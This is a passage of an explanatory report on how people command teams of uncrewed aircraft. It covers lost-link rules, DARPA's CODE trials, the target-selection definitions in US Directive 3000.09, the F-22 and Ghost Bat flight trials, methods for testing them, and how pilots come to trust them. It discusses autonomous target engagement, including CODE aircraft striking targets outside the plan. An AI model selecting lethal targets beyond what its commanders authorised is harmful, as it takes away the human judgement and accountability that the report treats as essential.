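The team first has to notice that a link has broken. Suppose each of the four flood-search aircraft reports every five seconds and one report in ten goes missing at random. If the software declares a lost link after three missed reports in a row, it will raise about three false alarms an hour across the four aircraft. If it waits for six, it will raise fewer than one in 300 hours. But it will then take 30 seconds to notice a real break, and an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time. In practice, missed reports also cluster, for instance when an aircraft passes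 behind a hill, so the lead might use a longer wait there.

What happens next depends on rules that the lead set before takeoff. These should cover which tasks continue, who takes charge of the vehicles still in contact with each other, and when they must come home. The rules should also limit what the vehicles may decide for themselves. The flood service's limits might look like this:

| What an aircraft may want to do without a link | Permission | Reason |
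|---|---|---|
| Finish its current search | Yes, until its battery reaches 30% | The lead expects it to be there |
| Take over the area of a failed aircraft | Yes, if both had orders to search the same district | It stays within the lead's plan |
| Climb to look for a signal | Only to the height limit | The helicopter may be above |
| Follow a person drifting downstream | Yes, to the district boundary | Losing sight of them could be fatal |
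| Drop a life raft | No | It carries only one, and the lead may know of someone in greater need |

The people who have lost contact with the aircraft rely on the same rules. The lead can't see the aircraft, but he can use the rules to work out where they are likely to be and keep the helicopter clear. If he wrongly assumes they have crashed and changes his plan, he may send another aircraft into their path.

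When the link returns, the lead and the aircraft each have out-of-date information about the other. Suppose aircraft 2 found two people on a roof five minutes into a 12-minute outage, and a boat rescued them four minutes later. If the aircraft's report appears on the map as new, the lead may send the helicopter to an empty roof. Each report therefore needs the time of the observation as well as the time it arrived. The aircraft should first send what it saw and did, then receive any changes to the plan, and keep to its old limits until the lead confirms new ones. Two aircraft that counted the same family separately also have to merge their reports, or the team will keep searching for people who don't exist.

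### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme was meant to let existing uncrewed aircraft work as a group under one mission commander in places where an enemy jams radio and satellite navigation.

In November 2018, DARPA described a three-week series of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones stood in for strike missiles. A mission commander gave them their objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for long periods. According to DARPA, the aircraft kept to the intent of the plan, shared information using little radio capacity, divided the work, and found and engaged targets behind simulated air defences, including some targets that were not in the original plan.

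The trials are good evidence that a group can keep working on a commander's objectives without hearing from the commander. But DARPA's account gives no success rate and does not compare the group with aircraft that simply followed fixed rules. Most of the aircraft were simulated, as were the enemy's defences. The account also concentrates on what the aircraft did during the break, so it is little help to a lead who wants to know what happened afterwards, when the commander had to catch up with decisions they had already made.

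It is harder to decide who should have authority over the unplanned targets. An aircraft that searches an extra field without permission wastes some battery, but an armed aircraft that chooses its own target may kill someone the commander would have spared.

### Who answers for what the software does?

Voshell and colleagues call one version of this problem a "responsibility-authority double-bind", in which a person must answer for the team's failures but the software has the authority to act. Suppose the flood team's planner moves an aircraft away from a roof to save battery, and nobody sees a child fall from it. The lead is responsible for the search, but he may have learned of the move only afterwards.

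A lead has real authority over an action only if he can find out about it in time, understand it and stop it. An arrangement can weaken that authority without removing any formal power. In the Munich experiment, pilots could refuse or change every proposal, yet those who received a single proposal seemed to know less about where their aircraft were.

A team lead can exercise authority over machines in two main ways. The first is to intervene while they act, and Voshell and colleagues recommend giving the lead the displays and controls to do so. The second is to set limits in advance on what the software may do, which suits actions too fast for intervention, such as avoiding a collision. The lead can fairly be held responsible for those limits if he chose them and understood what they allowed, but not for a fault that made the software ignore them. The developers and whoever approved the system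 should share responsibility for such a fault.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that a person should remain the ultimate decision-maker. Commanders' authority carries responsibility and accountability, and he argues that software may not reliably make the judgements about civilians that the law of war requires. In one example, an F-35A pilot commands a mission against air defences with uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bats, which suggest a change of formation when a new threat appears. The pilot sets limits, lets them make small manoeuvres, and keeps the decisions about lethal force and the order of the attack.

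In another example, two F-35As lose most of their communications on the way to a target. The pilots check their fuel, the threats and the risk of unintended harm, and decide to continue by a safer route. Australian doctrine allows for this by centralising command and leaving execution to the people on the spot, who act on the commander's intent.

In these invented cases, the software works as intended and the people have time to think, so they illustrate a sensible division of authority but don't test it. A more revealing case would be one where a Ghost Bat makes a permitted manoeuvre that exposes another aircraft to a missile. The commander would have authorised that kind of manoeuvre without choosing that particular one.

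### What US policy requires of commanders

The US rules on this question apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to a flood search. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

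Under the directive, whether a weapon system is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. So a lead who orders uncrewed aircraft to attack two missile launchers marked on a map has selected the targets. If the lead orders them to attack any launcher in the valley, the aircraft select the targets, and the system is autonomous.

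Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the services field them. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

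The directive divides the remaining duties among several groups:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon | Use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Combatant commanders, the senior officers who command US forces in a region or function | Use each weapon only in ways that fit its design, testing, operator training and approval, and get specific approval before using or modifying it in ways that call for senior review |
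| The military services | Certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement, and make sure operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can't do |

A team lead who directs armed uncrewed aircraft belongs to the first group. The lead has to know what the weapon will do in the expected conditions, because nobody can take appropriate care with a system they don't understand. The directive therefore also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

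The rules for a lost link have changed. Barnes and colleagues quote a clause from the 2012 version that required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that it would not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 version has no such clause, but it requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so it has to stop.

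The definitions also still limit what a semi-autonomous weapon may do alone. A fielded weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails, as the CODE aircraft did in tests, would not count as semi-autonomous and would normally need the senior review. The 2023 rules therefore permit this behaviour if the reviewers approve it, whereas the old clause ruled it out for semi-autonomous weapons.

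Critics think the central phrase is too loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive repeated the wording about human judgement instead of clarifying it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, and 42 states argued in 2025 for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how much a lead must know about a particular attack. The American wording is practical because it lets the right amount of judgement vary, and defending a ship against missiles leaves much less time than attacking a building. But it also gives a lead little support when a superior thinks less judgement would do.

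The directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July.

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to cover software that assigns targets to other weapons, which would include a software team lead in an armed mission. Its reason is that people still tend to think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that strikes. Just Security recommends tighter definitions and sees no need for a wholesale overhaul. The 2023 definitions arguably cover a software lead already. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If a software lead selected the targets and no person confirmed them, the drones that attacked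 them would not qualify as semi-autonomous, even if each one followed the software lead's instructions exactly.

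## What have flight trials shown, and what can they not show?

In 2025 and 2026, fighter pilots and other airborne crews began directing uncrewed jets in flight. Most of the American trials prepared for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets designed to fly under the direction of crewed aircraft. The US Air Force has chosen two designs for the first batch, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 in a fleet of 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The F-22 will be the first fighter to direct them, and because it has only one seat, its pilot will have to fly the jet and lead the team alone.

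Each of the main trials used a stand-in for some part of a combat mission:

| Date | Who gave the orders | Which aircraft received them | What stood in for part of a real mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An operator aboard an airborne E-7A | Two MQ-28s and one simulated aircraft | The third uncrewed aircraft |
| Mid-2025 | Pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E | Two XQ-58As each | A training scenario |
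| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | The mission, and the MQ-20 itself |
| December 2025 | Authorisation to fire came through an E-7A | One MQ-28 | A target drone as the enemy fighter |
| Reported January 2026 | A simulated F/A-18 | Two BQM-177A target drones | The fighter and the enemy aircraft |
| February 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | The enemy aircraft, and the MQ-20 itself |
| Reported June 2026 | A pilot in an F-35 on the ground | One MQ-20 | The fighter's flight, and the MQ-20 itself |
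| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | The combat tasks |

### A tablet in the cockpit

*Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) is the Air Force Research Laboratory's account of the mid-2025 trial in Florida. The two pilots each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, which are low-cost uncrewed jets, in an air combat exercise. The later trials with F-22s used one uncrewed aircraft at a time.

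In the first F-22 trial, flown over Nevada on 21 October 2025, the pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that had served for years as a test aircraft for autonomy. The companies involved announced the flight in November. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the pilot used a tablet and that a new radio in each aircraft carried the orders. General Atomics called the mission hypothetical and did not list the orders.

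General Atomics paid for this flight while competing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft contract, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22, then announced that it had led the work. Lockheed Martin (2025) described the cockpit interface as "simple and intuitive" but offered no measurements.

Some of the people building these interfaces are less sure about tablets. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, had tried one in a jet and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone manage its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting without being the final answer. Atwood's remark is one person's impression of an earlier flight, but it is the most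 direct evidence on pilot workload in the accounts of these trials.

In February 2026 an F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The F-22 pilot ordered the MQ-20 to fly to set points, hold a patrol pattern and engage simulated enemy aircraft. Air Force Times, working from a company release, reports that the two aircraft exchanged messages continuously. It also reports that the pilot's interface was on the MQ-20 and the autonomy software on the F-22. These are probably reversed, since the same interface ran on a cockpit tablet in the F-35 trial.

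In that trial, also at Edwards, the F-35 stayed on the ground while its pilot commanded an airborne MQ-20 for 3.5 hours. Airforce Technology reports that the orders travelled over radio links both within and beyond the line of sight. A long flight with a parked fighter is a sensible way to check those links. But the pilot did not also have to fly, which Atwood found hard to combine with using a tablet, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an F-35 pilot could do this in the air.

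The US Navy made the opposite substitution, using a simulated F/A-18 to direct two real BQM-177As, jets normally used as targets (NAVAIR, 2026). Their task was to defend patrol areas against two simulated opponents. The uncrewed aircraft had to fly real manoeuvres, without any risk to a fighter or its pilot.

### The first orders to a YFQ-44A

In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both new uncrewed jets but did not control them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. The pilot gave high-level directives, which the YFQ-44A's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

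This was delegation in the sense used earlier, but the Air Force has published too little to show how much it delegated. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the service did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or details of the autonomy software. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports a November statement by Shield AI, a software company, that its Hivemind software had carried out the pilot's directives. That identifies the software but not what it decided.

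The missing details matter because "high-level" covers a wide range of orders. An aircraft told to "defend this area" must choose where to fly, what to watch and when to respond, while one told to "fly to this point and hold" chooses only its path. A successful flight under the second order would be weak evidence that the aircraft could carry out the first.

The Air Force had awarded both manufacturers production contracts in June, about four months before this flight, the first public demonstration of a fighter pilot directing one of the new aircraft. It may have had good reasons to buy them before then, including results it has not released.

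Shield AI also announced that several of the jets had flown in formation on 26 October and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first such flight. The company did not say how many aircraft took part or which types, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Coordination among the uncrewed aircraft could let a pilot give fewer orders, but a report without results from pilots can't show how many fewer.

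The YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A did so in November, each at a digital target, one that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the July test as part of a staged series. Before the aircraft fired, engineers checked its handling with inert weapons aboard, and testers then confirmed in a simulated environment that it followed operators' commands to the weapon.

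The Air Force states that these jets will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person decides to fire and the software carries out the steps, but they conflict if the pilot sets the parameters in advance and the software later decides that a target meets them. The announcement does not specify where the operator was or when he or she gave the order, so the July test doesn't show which arrangement the Air Force intends.

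An exercise called Emerald Flag was scheduled to bring both types together with existing combat forces in December 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

### Ghost Bats and an E-7A crew

In Australia's trials, operators aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft commanded uncrewed aircraft from consoles in the cabin while other people flew the plane. In June 2025, at the Woomera range, one operator controlled two real MQ-28 Ghost Bats and one simulated aircraft at the same time, according to Portal Obronny's *Przełomowy moment Boeinga i RAAF*. Boeing developed the software with Australian and American government laboratories.

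An E-7A operator controlling three aircraft and an F-22 pilot controlling one are not doing comparable jobs. The operator can look at a screen for a minute without endangering the E-7A, but a single-seat pilot can't, so a ratio of aircraft to operators measured in the E-7A's cabin would probably be too high for a fighter cockpit.

The most complete trial came in December 2025. An MQ-28, an E-7A and an F/A-18F took off from separate places and linked up in flight. The F/A-18F detected and tracked a fighter-class target drone and shared the data. According to OKDiario's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough*, the MQ-28 then moved into position, received authorisation through the E-7A and fired a missile that destroyed the target. Because the trial used three aircraft and a physical target, it is stronger evidence of teamwork than the American shots at digital targets.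 The account does not cover how often the crews had to correct the MQ-28, how long the authorisation took, or whether the target tried to escape.

The MQ-28 then joined Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the western Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July 2026. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* had announced that it would fly offensive and defensive missions against aircraft, with a person involved in every critical decision. Boeing afterwards emphasised results about moving and maintaining the aircraft away from its home base, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*. Those results don't show how well a pilot and an MQ-28 work together.

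The latest result is the MQ-28's first bomb drop on a ground target, reported on 1 December in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test* (Scanlon, 2026). The drop widens the range of weapons the aircraft has used.

### No figures for workload, errors or interventions

The announcements and press reports of these flights don't include measurements of pilot workload, error counts or how often a person had to step in. The Air Force and the companies may well have this data. TWZ notes that outsiders don't know how much testing of this kind the services have already done in secret, and an air force has reasons to keep an enemy from learning how often its pilots get confused.

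Without the figures, the trials show only that orders can travel from a cockpit to an uncrewed jet and that the jet can act on them. That is an advance on the simulator studies, in which the aircraft and radio links were all software, but the simulator studies provide more information about the pilot. The published results of the Munich jet trial, for example, include delegation times and error counts, and nothing comparable has been published for the F-22 trials.

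A single successful flight is also weak evidence of reliability. An aircraft that fails on half of its flights has an even chance of succeeding on the first one. To be 95% confident that fewer than one flight in ten will fail, testers need 29 flights in a row without a failure, because an aircraft that failed exactly one time in ten would achieve this less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). For fewer than one in a hundred, they need about 300. These figures assume that flights are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test conditions match those in service, but none of these assumptions holds for long.

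### Why a team is harder to test than an aircraft

Testers can't try every situation. Suppose ten conditions vary from mission to mission, such as the weather, the fuel remaining, the number of enemy aircraft and the quality of the radio link, and each has four possible values. There are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Testing them all at one flight a day would take nearly 3,000 years.

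Testers can instead test every pair of values together at least once, for example a weak radio link with low fuel. There are 720 such pairs and each flight includes 45 of them, so 16 flights would be enough in theory, and a few dozen might be enough in practice. This would catch a fault that needs two conditions, but could easily miss one that appears only when the link is weak, fuel is low and two enemy aircraft approach from behind. An enemy will also look for the combinations that the testers skipped.

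Simulation can run through thousands of situations overnight, many more than flight trials can. According to D'Urso, Anduril tested cockpit command in two kinds of simulation before the October flight. In software-in-the-loop testing, the flight software runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, it runs on the equipment the aircraft carries. Results from either method are only as good as the model of the aircraft, the weather and the enemy, but a few real flights can check that model. White said one purpose of the July missile test was to let engineers compare their digital models with actual data.

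The software also changes between tests. MilitaryLeak's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) reports that one YFQ-44A switched between two companies' autonomy software during a single flight, which a common software architecture makes easier. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. This would help it fix faults quickly, but if every update counts as a new system, the run of 29 flights has to start again after each one.

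In practice, testers would still use some of the earlier evidence after a small change. They can rerun old scenarios on the new version, look for differences, and then use their flights to test whatever the update could have affected. That can be hard to identify. A change to how an aircraft estimates its fuel might also change which aircraft the planner sends to a distant task, and so what the pilot sees and has to decide.

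People also change their behavior. Suppose an uncrewed jet turns slightly late, so pilots learn to order turns early. If an update then corrects the delay, the pilots' habit makes the aircraft turn too soon. The team performs worse, at least until the pilots adjust, but a test of the software alone would show only that the software had improved.

Surprise is especially hard to study because a particular failure can surprise a pilot only once, and after that she watches for it. To learn how 30 unprepared pilots respond, testers need 30 pilots who haven't heard about the failure from each other, and they can't use the test crews who have been flying the aircraft for months.

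Skilled pilots also hide software faults by correcting for them. If an uncrewed jet reaches its target on all ten missions, but on four of them the pilot first turns it away from a restricted area, the mission record is ten successes, while the software succeeded by itself in at most six. Some of the four interventions may have been unnecessary, so the testers should replay each one in simulation without the pilot's order to see what the aircraft would have done.

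### Usability, usefulness and impact

Voshell and colleagues proposed testing their air-mission design at three levels: usability (whether people can work the controls and displays), usefulness (whether these support sound decisions), and impact (whether the team meets its objectives and still understands the situation). They consider ordinary usability tests necessary but insufficient.

For an F-22 pilot with two uncrewed jets, the three levels might look like this:

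| Level | What the testers would do | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Ask the pilot to give ten set orders while flying a simulator | Time per order, wrong orders, lapses in flying |
| Usefulness | Offer a task that suits one jet better, because the other is low on fuel | Whether the pilot picks the right jet and knows why |
| Impact | Fly whole missions with and without the jets, and insert failures | Targets found, aircraft lost, failures noticed in time, accuracy of the pilot's picture |

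A design can do well at one level of testing and badly at the next. The Munich helicopter pilots who received a single proposal handled requests fastest but seemed to know less about where their own aircraft were. A usability test would have favoured that design, but an impact test might have rejected it if a mission had depended on that knowledge.

Most of the published flights don't reach any of the three levels, because they show only that an order arrives and the aircraft carries it out. Some unpublished work may go further. Air Force Materiel Command describes an April 2026 exercise with the YFQ-44A as operator-led experimentation to develop tactics. Crews who try to use an aircraft for a purpose soon learn what information they lack, which is evidence about usefulness even without a formal experiment.

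Voshell and colleagues propose testing impact in exercises that mix live, virtual and constructive elements. Live means real people in real aircraft, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means simulated people in simulated aircraft. The Navy's trial used this kind of mix. The main advantage of such exercises is that testers can run the same enemy attack ten times and change one thing, such as when a radio link fails. But a simulator can't reproduce the acceleration or danger of a real fight, so it represents the pilot's hardest moments least well.

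An impact test also needs a suitable comparison. If an F-22 with two uncrewed jets shoots down more simulated opponents than an F-22 alone, the reason may be the extra missiles rather than good cooperation between the pilot and the jets. It would be better to compare the team with the same F-22 and jets flying fixed routes, or with the F-22 and a second crewed fighter that carries as many missiles as the two jets. The first comparison shows what the pilot's orders add, and the second helps an air force decide whether to buy uncrewed jets or more crewed fighters.

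### Trust that matches reliability

An aircraft can pass all these tests and still be a poor partner if its pilot ignores it or follows it into a mistake. In a 2004 paper cited by Voshell and colleagues, John Lee and Katrina See describe trust in automation as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

Calibration is more than an overall match between two percentages. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and three pilots respond differently:

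| Pilot | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Checks the doubtful ones | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The second pilot makes the worst decisions of the three, even though accepting 80% of proposals from software that is right 80% of the time looks like perfect calibration. The third does best by telling good proposals from bad.

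Pilots' trust in the software also has to vary with conditions. Software that is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 50% of the time under jamming will average 80% if a third of its work takes place under jamming. A pilot who expects that average everywhere will rely on the software too little in clear conditions and too much under jamming.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If checking a proposal takes 20 seconds and catches every error, and an error wastes ten minutes, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above one in 30 (20 ÷ 600). A pilot who checks software that is right 95% of the time may therefore be well calibrated. If an error wastes only a minute, checking saves time only when the chance of an error is above one in three, and the same pilot should skip the check. In combat, the 20-second delay may do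 more harm than the error.

Researchers measure trust in several ways, and the results don't always agree. Questionnaires that ask people how far they trust a system are cheap to run, but answers can stay the same while behaviour improves, as may have happened in the Munich transparency experiment. A more precise method is to ask the pilot to predict how many of the next 20 tasks the aircraft will complete, then compare the prediction with the result. The difference shows how far the pilot overestimates or underestimates the aircraft, provided the 20 tasks are typical.

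Observing what people do measures reliance more directly. Testers can count how many proposals a pilot accepts or rejects, as in Mercado's experiment, and how often she checks the aircraft's status or takes over. But a pilot may accept a proposal because she is too busy to consider it, or take over because she enjoys the task. The Munich fighter pilots monitored the aircraft lightly, which was appropriate because it never failed, but would have been a serious mistake if it had failed once an hour. Reliance data mean little without a record of how reliable the software was at the time, and published reports of the flight trials include neither.

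### Should trust come from training or evidence?

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in 2022 that "teaming must be built in from the very beginning". *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) summarises her case. She expected the new jets' effectiveness to depend mainly on how well they team with people, more than on their sensors and weapons. She wanted operators to join development early and get the tools to understand how the aircraft should perform. Otherwise, pilots might not fully trust the aircraft, and might lose control of it or become overloaded in a chaotic fight.

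Pilots build trust in each other by training together until they can predict what the other will do. Training with an uncrewed jet can also teach them what a reliability figure leaves out, such as how the jet behaves just before it runs into trouble. Involving pilots early also gives them a chance to fix a bad design while changes are still cheap.

Training may increase pilots' trust in an aircraft regardless of how reliable it is. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Suppose a jet mishandles one task in a hundred. A pilot who watches it perform 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Most pilots would finish that training thinking the jet more reliable than it is, and the few who saw two or three failures would think it less reliable than it is.

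Lee and See also recommended showing operators how the automation has performed in the past. A test record can include far more tasks than any pilot will see, and can report results in clear conditions separately from results under jamming. But it covers only the version the testers flew and the opponents they thought of. If the software changes every night, the record may not describe the version the pilot is using. It is also unclear whether a pilot in a fight can use a success rate of 93%, since it doesn't identify which of the next 14 proposals is likely to be bad.

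Evidence should probably set the level of trust, and training should teach pilots to apply it. Trainers could insert failures into simulator missions under the conditions where the tests found them. They would have to make failures more frequent than in the real aircraft to give pilots enough practice, and then tell pilots the true rate so that they don't expect constant failures in flight. After an update that changes how the aircraft fails, both the test record and the drills would need revising.

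An experiment could test how flight experience and study of the test record affect whether pilots rely on uncrewed jets appropriately. One group could spend extra hours flying with the jets, a second could spend the same time studying the test record, and a third could do half of each. All three would then fly missions in which the software failed at preset rates, more often under jamming than in clear conditions. The main result would be how many of the software's good proposals each group accepted and how many bad ones it refused, with trust ratings as a secondary result.

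## Which technology gaps have official reviews named, and which have closed?

In 2012, a Defense Science Board review of uncrewed vehicle technology listed testing and trust among the unsolved problems. Its task force separated working capabilities that the services hardly used from problems that still needed research. Official reviews in 2015, 2016 and 2021 covered many of the same problems, so comparing the lists gives a rough check on what has changed since 2012.

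### What the Board listed in 2012

The task force named four proven single-vehicle functions that the services used unevenly: automatic takeoff and landing, flying between waypoints, returning to base after a lost link, and path planning. Other functions had worked well in laboratories but seldom reached the field: detecting faults in a vehicle, managing communications, planning missions and supporting decisions, and preparing responses to abnormal events. Team leads and commanders do much of the work in this second group, so existing software could have helped every rank.

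The task force also described six areas of research, with the state of the art and the gaps in each:

| Area | Available in 2012 but little used | Still needing research |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising well-defined objects in good conditions, and marking places for an analyst to check | Combining what many vehicles see, spotting sudden threats, and noticing failed or deceived sensors |
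| Planning | Computing near-optimal plans on the vehicle or the operator's control unit | Drawing on what the user knows, and deciding when to replan or ask |
| Learning | Learning to steer ground vehicles and to recognise objects | Learning in places that are both unmapped and changing, from fewer hand-labelled examples |
| Human interaction | Established principles for designing controls and displays | Showing what a vehicle is doing and why, and modelling what its operator needs to know |
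| Ordinary language | Simple commands from a small vocabulary | Connecting words to places, objects and actions |
| Coordination | Swarms of cheap vehicles, and mixed air and ground teams | Matching the kind of coordination to the mission, and predicting a group's behaviour |

"Available" often meant only that a research programme had made something work. For example, the task force thought that many solutions existed for helping uncrewed aircraft avoid other aircraft, but they still had to be made robust and fitted to existing equipment and organisations.

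### The lists of 2015, 2016 and 2021

Bornstein (2015), who led the group that coordinated autonomy research across the services, divided the Pentagon's research into four areas in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Of the $149 million in the 2015 budget request, $73 million was for interaction between people and machines, $51 million for machine perception and reasoning, and $13 million for teams of vehicles. Only $9 million, about 6%, was for testing, although the Board had asked for new test methods three years earlier.

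Bornstein ended with seven "enduring gaps". Six largely repeated the Board's concerns: open software architectures, planning under uncertainty, cooperation in large mixed groups, robust learning, natural communication, and a shared understanding of intent. The seventh was how to assess the safety of systems that change their behaviour as they learn.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concentrates on whether people can tell when to rely on a machine. It lists six barriers to trust:

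- The machine may sense and reason very differently from a person.
- It may not know that it is outside its design limits.
- Its teammates may be unable to see what it is doing, predict it, correct it or reconstruct its reasons afterwards.
- People and machines may not know each other's goals.
- The controls may be too slow.
- Software that learns may outgrow the tests it passed.

The US National Academies' 2021 report on human-AI teaming, from a committee chaired by Mica Endsley, focused more on how people and AI work together than on the vehicle. Its research agenda included shared situation awareness, transparency, trust, bias and training. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, still called trust and explainability significant challenges.

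### What has changed

In the table below, "closed" means crews use the capability in service, or it has worked repeatedly on the kind of vehicle that needs it. "Narrowed" means it has worked in simulators or staged demonstrations. "Open" means public evidence does not show it working in the conditions that made it difficult. Secret trials could change some of these ratings.

The newest evidence on planning comes from a company release. According to Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), General Atomics and a US Navy strike-planning office worked together on a demonstration with an MQ-20 on 10 September 2026. The release is weak evidence about the quality of the plans because the company is describing its own demonstration.

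| Gap | What the reviews said | Best evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic takeoff and landing | Proven but underused (2012) | None newer than the 2023 rules for the MQ-9 | Closed on the MQ-9: the main crew can do both by satellite |
| Planning with a person | Planners made little use of what users know (2012) | The September 2026 MQ-20 demonstration | Narrowed: pilots accepted help in simulators, but flights have produced no public figures on plan quality |
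| Alerts and transparency | Displays should show what a vehicle is doing and why (2012, 2015) | A 2025 survey reporting better performance, sometimes with more workload | Narrowed: explanations help people judge proposals, mostly in simulators |
| Orders in ordinary language | No known uncrewed vehicle accepted them (2012) | Fighter pilots used tablets in the trials that described their controls | Narrowed: language models can interpret free phrasing, but the flights give no error rates for spoken orders |
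| One person directing many vehicles | Demonstrations had not explored serious failures (2012) | An E-7A operator directed two real jets and a simulated one | Narrowed: it works in staged missions |
| Working through a lost link | Teams must cope with limited communications (2015) | Accounts of the new jets' flights describe no long break | Narrowed: DARPA's CODE aircraft kept working through breaks in 2018 |
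| Testing and trust | Old test methods do not suit software that makes its own choices (2012, 2015, 2016) | Successful flights, without published error or intervention counts | Open: outsiders cannot tell how far to rely on the aircraft |
| Perception in unfamiliar or deceptive surroundings | Recognition worked in favourable conditions (2012), and deception was a hard problem (2015) | Shots at digital targets and at a drone that another aircraft was tracking | Open: the opponents did little or nothing to deceive the software |
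| Brittleness | Software failed when crews used it in new ways (2012), and machines did not know their limits (2016) | Planned flights in chosen conditions | Open: published results do not cover surprises |
| Recognising a teammate's state and intent | Understanding a commander's intent was a hard problem (2015) | Pilots' directives carried out in flight | Open: following an order does not show that software understood its purpose |
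| Learning after fielding | Systems that learn outgrow their tests (2016) | Rapid software changes on a new jet | Open: fixed software between updates avoids the hardest part |
| Separating autonomy software from the vehicle | The government should own it and be able to change supplier (2012) | Two companies' software on one jet in a single flight | Closed for the new jets: a common standard connects them to outside software |

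### Perception in unfamiliar or deceptive surroundings

In 2012 the task force found that programmes put most of their perception work into navigation, and much less into understanding what a vehicle's sensors detected during its mission. Even navigation remained difficult in some cases, because a ground vehicle that measures distances with a laser can detect something in its path but must also distinguish a bush it can drive over from tall weeds that hide a rock or the edge of a creek.

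Image-recognition software has improved greatly since then, mostly because engineers train neural networks on huge collections of pictures. It is still least dependable on things missing from those pictures. Suppose engineers trained the flood service's detector on thermal video shot on cold nights, when people stand out against the roofs. On a sunny afternoon the tiles may be as warm as skin, which makes people on them hard to distinguish. The software may then wrongly report, with high confidence, that the roof is empty.

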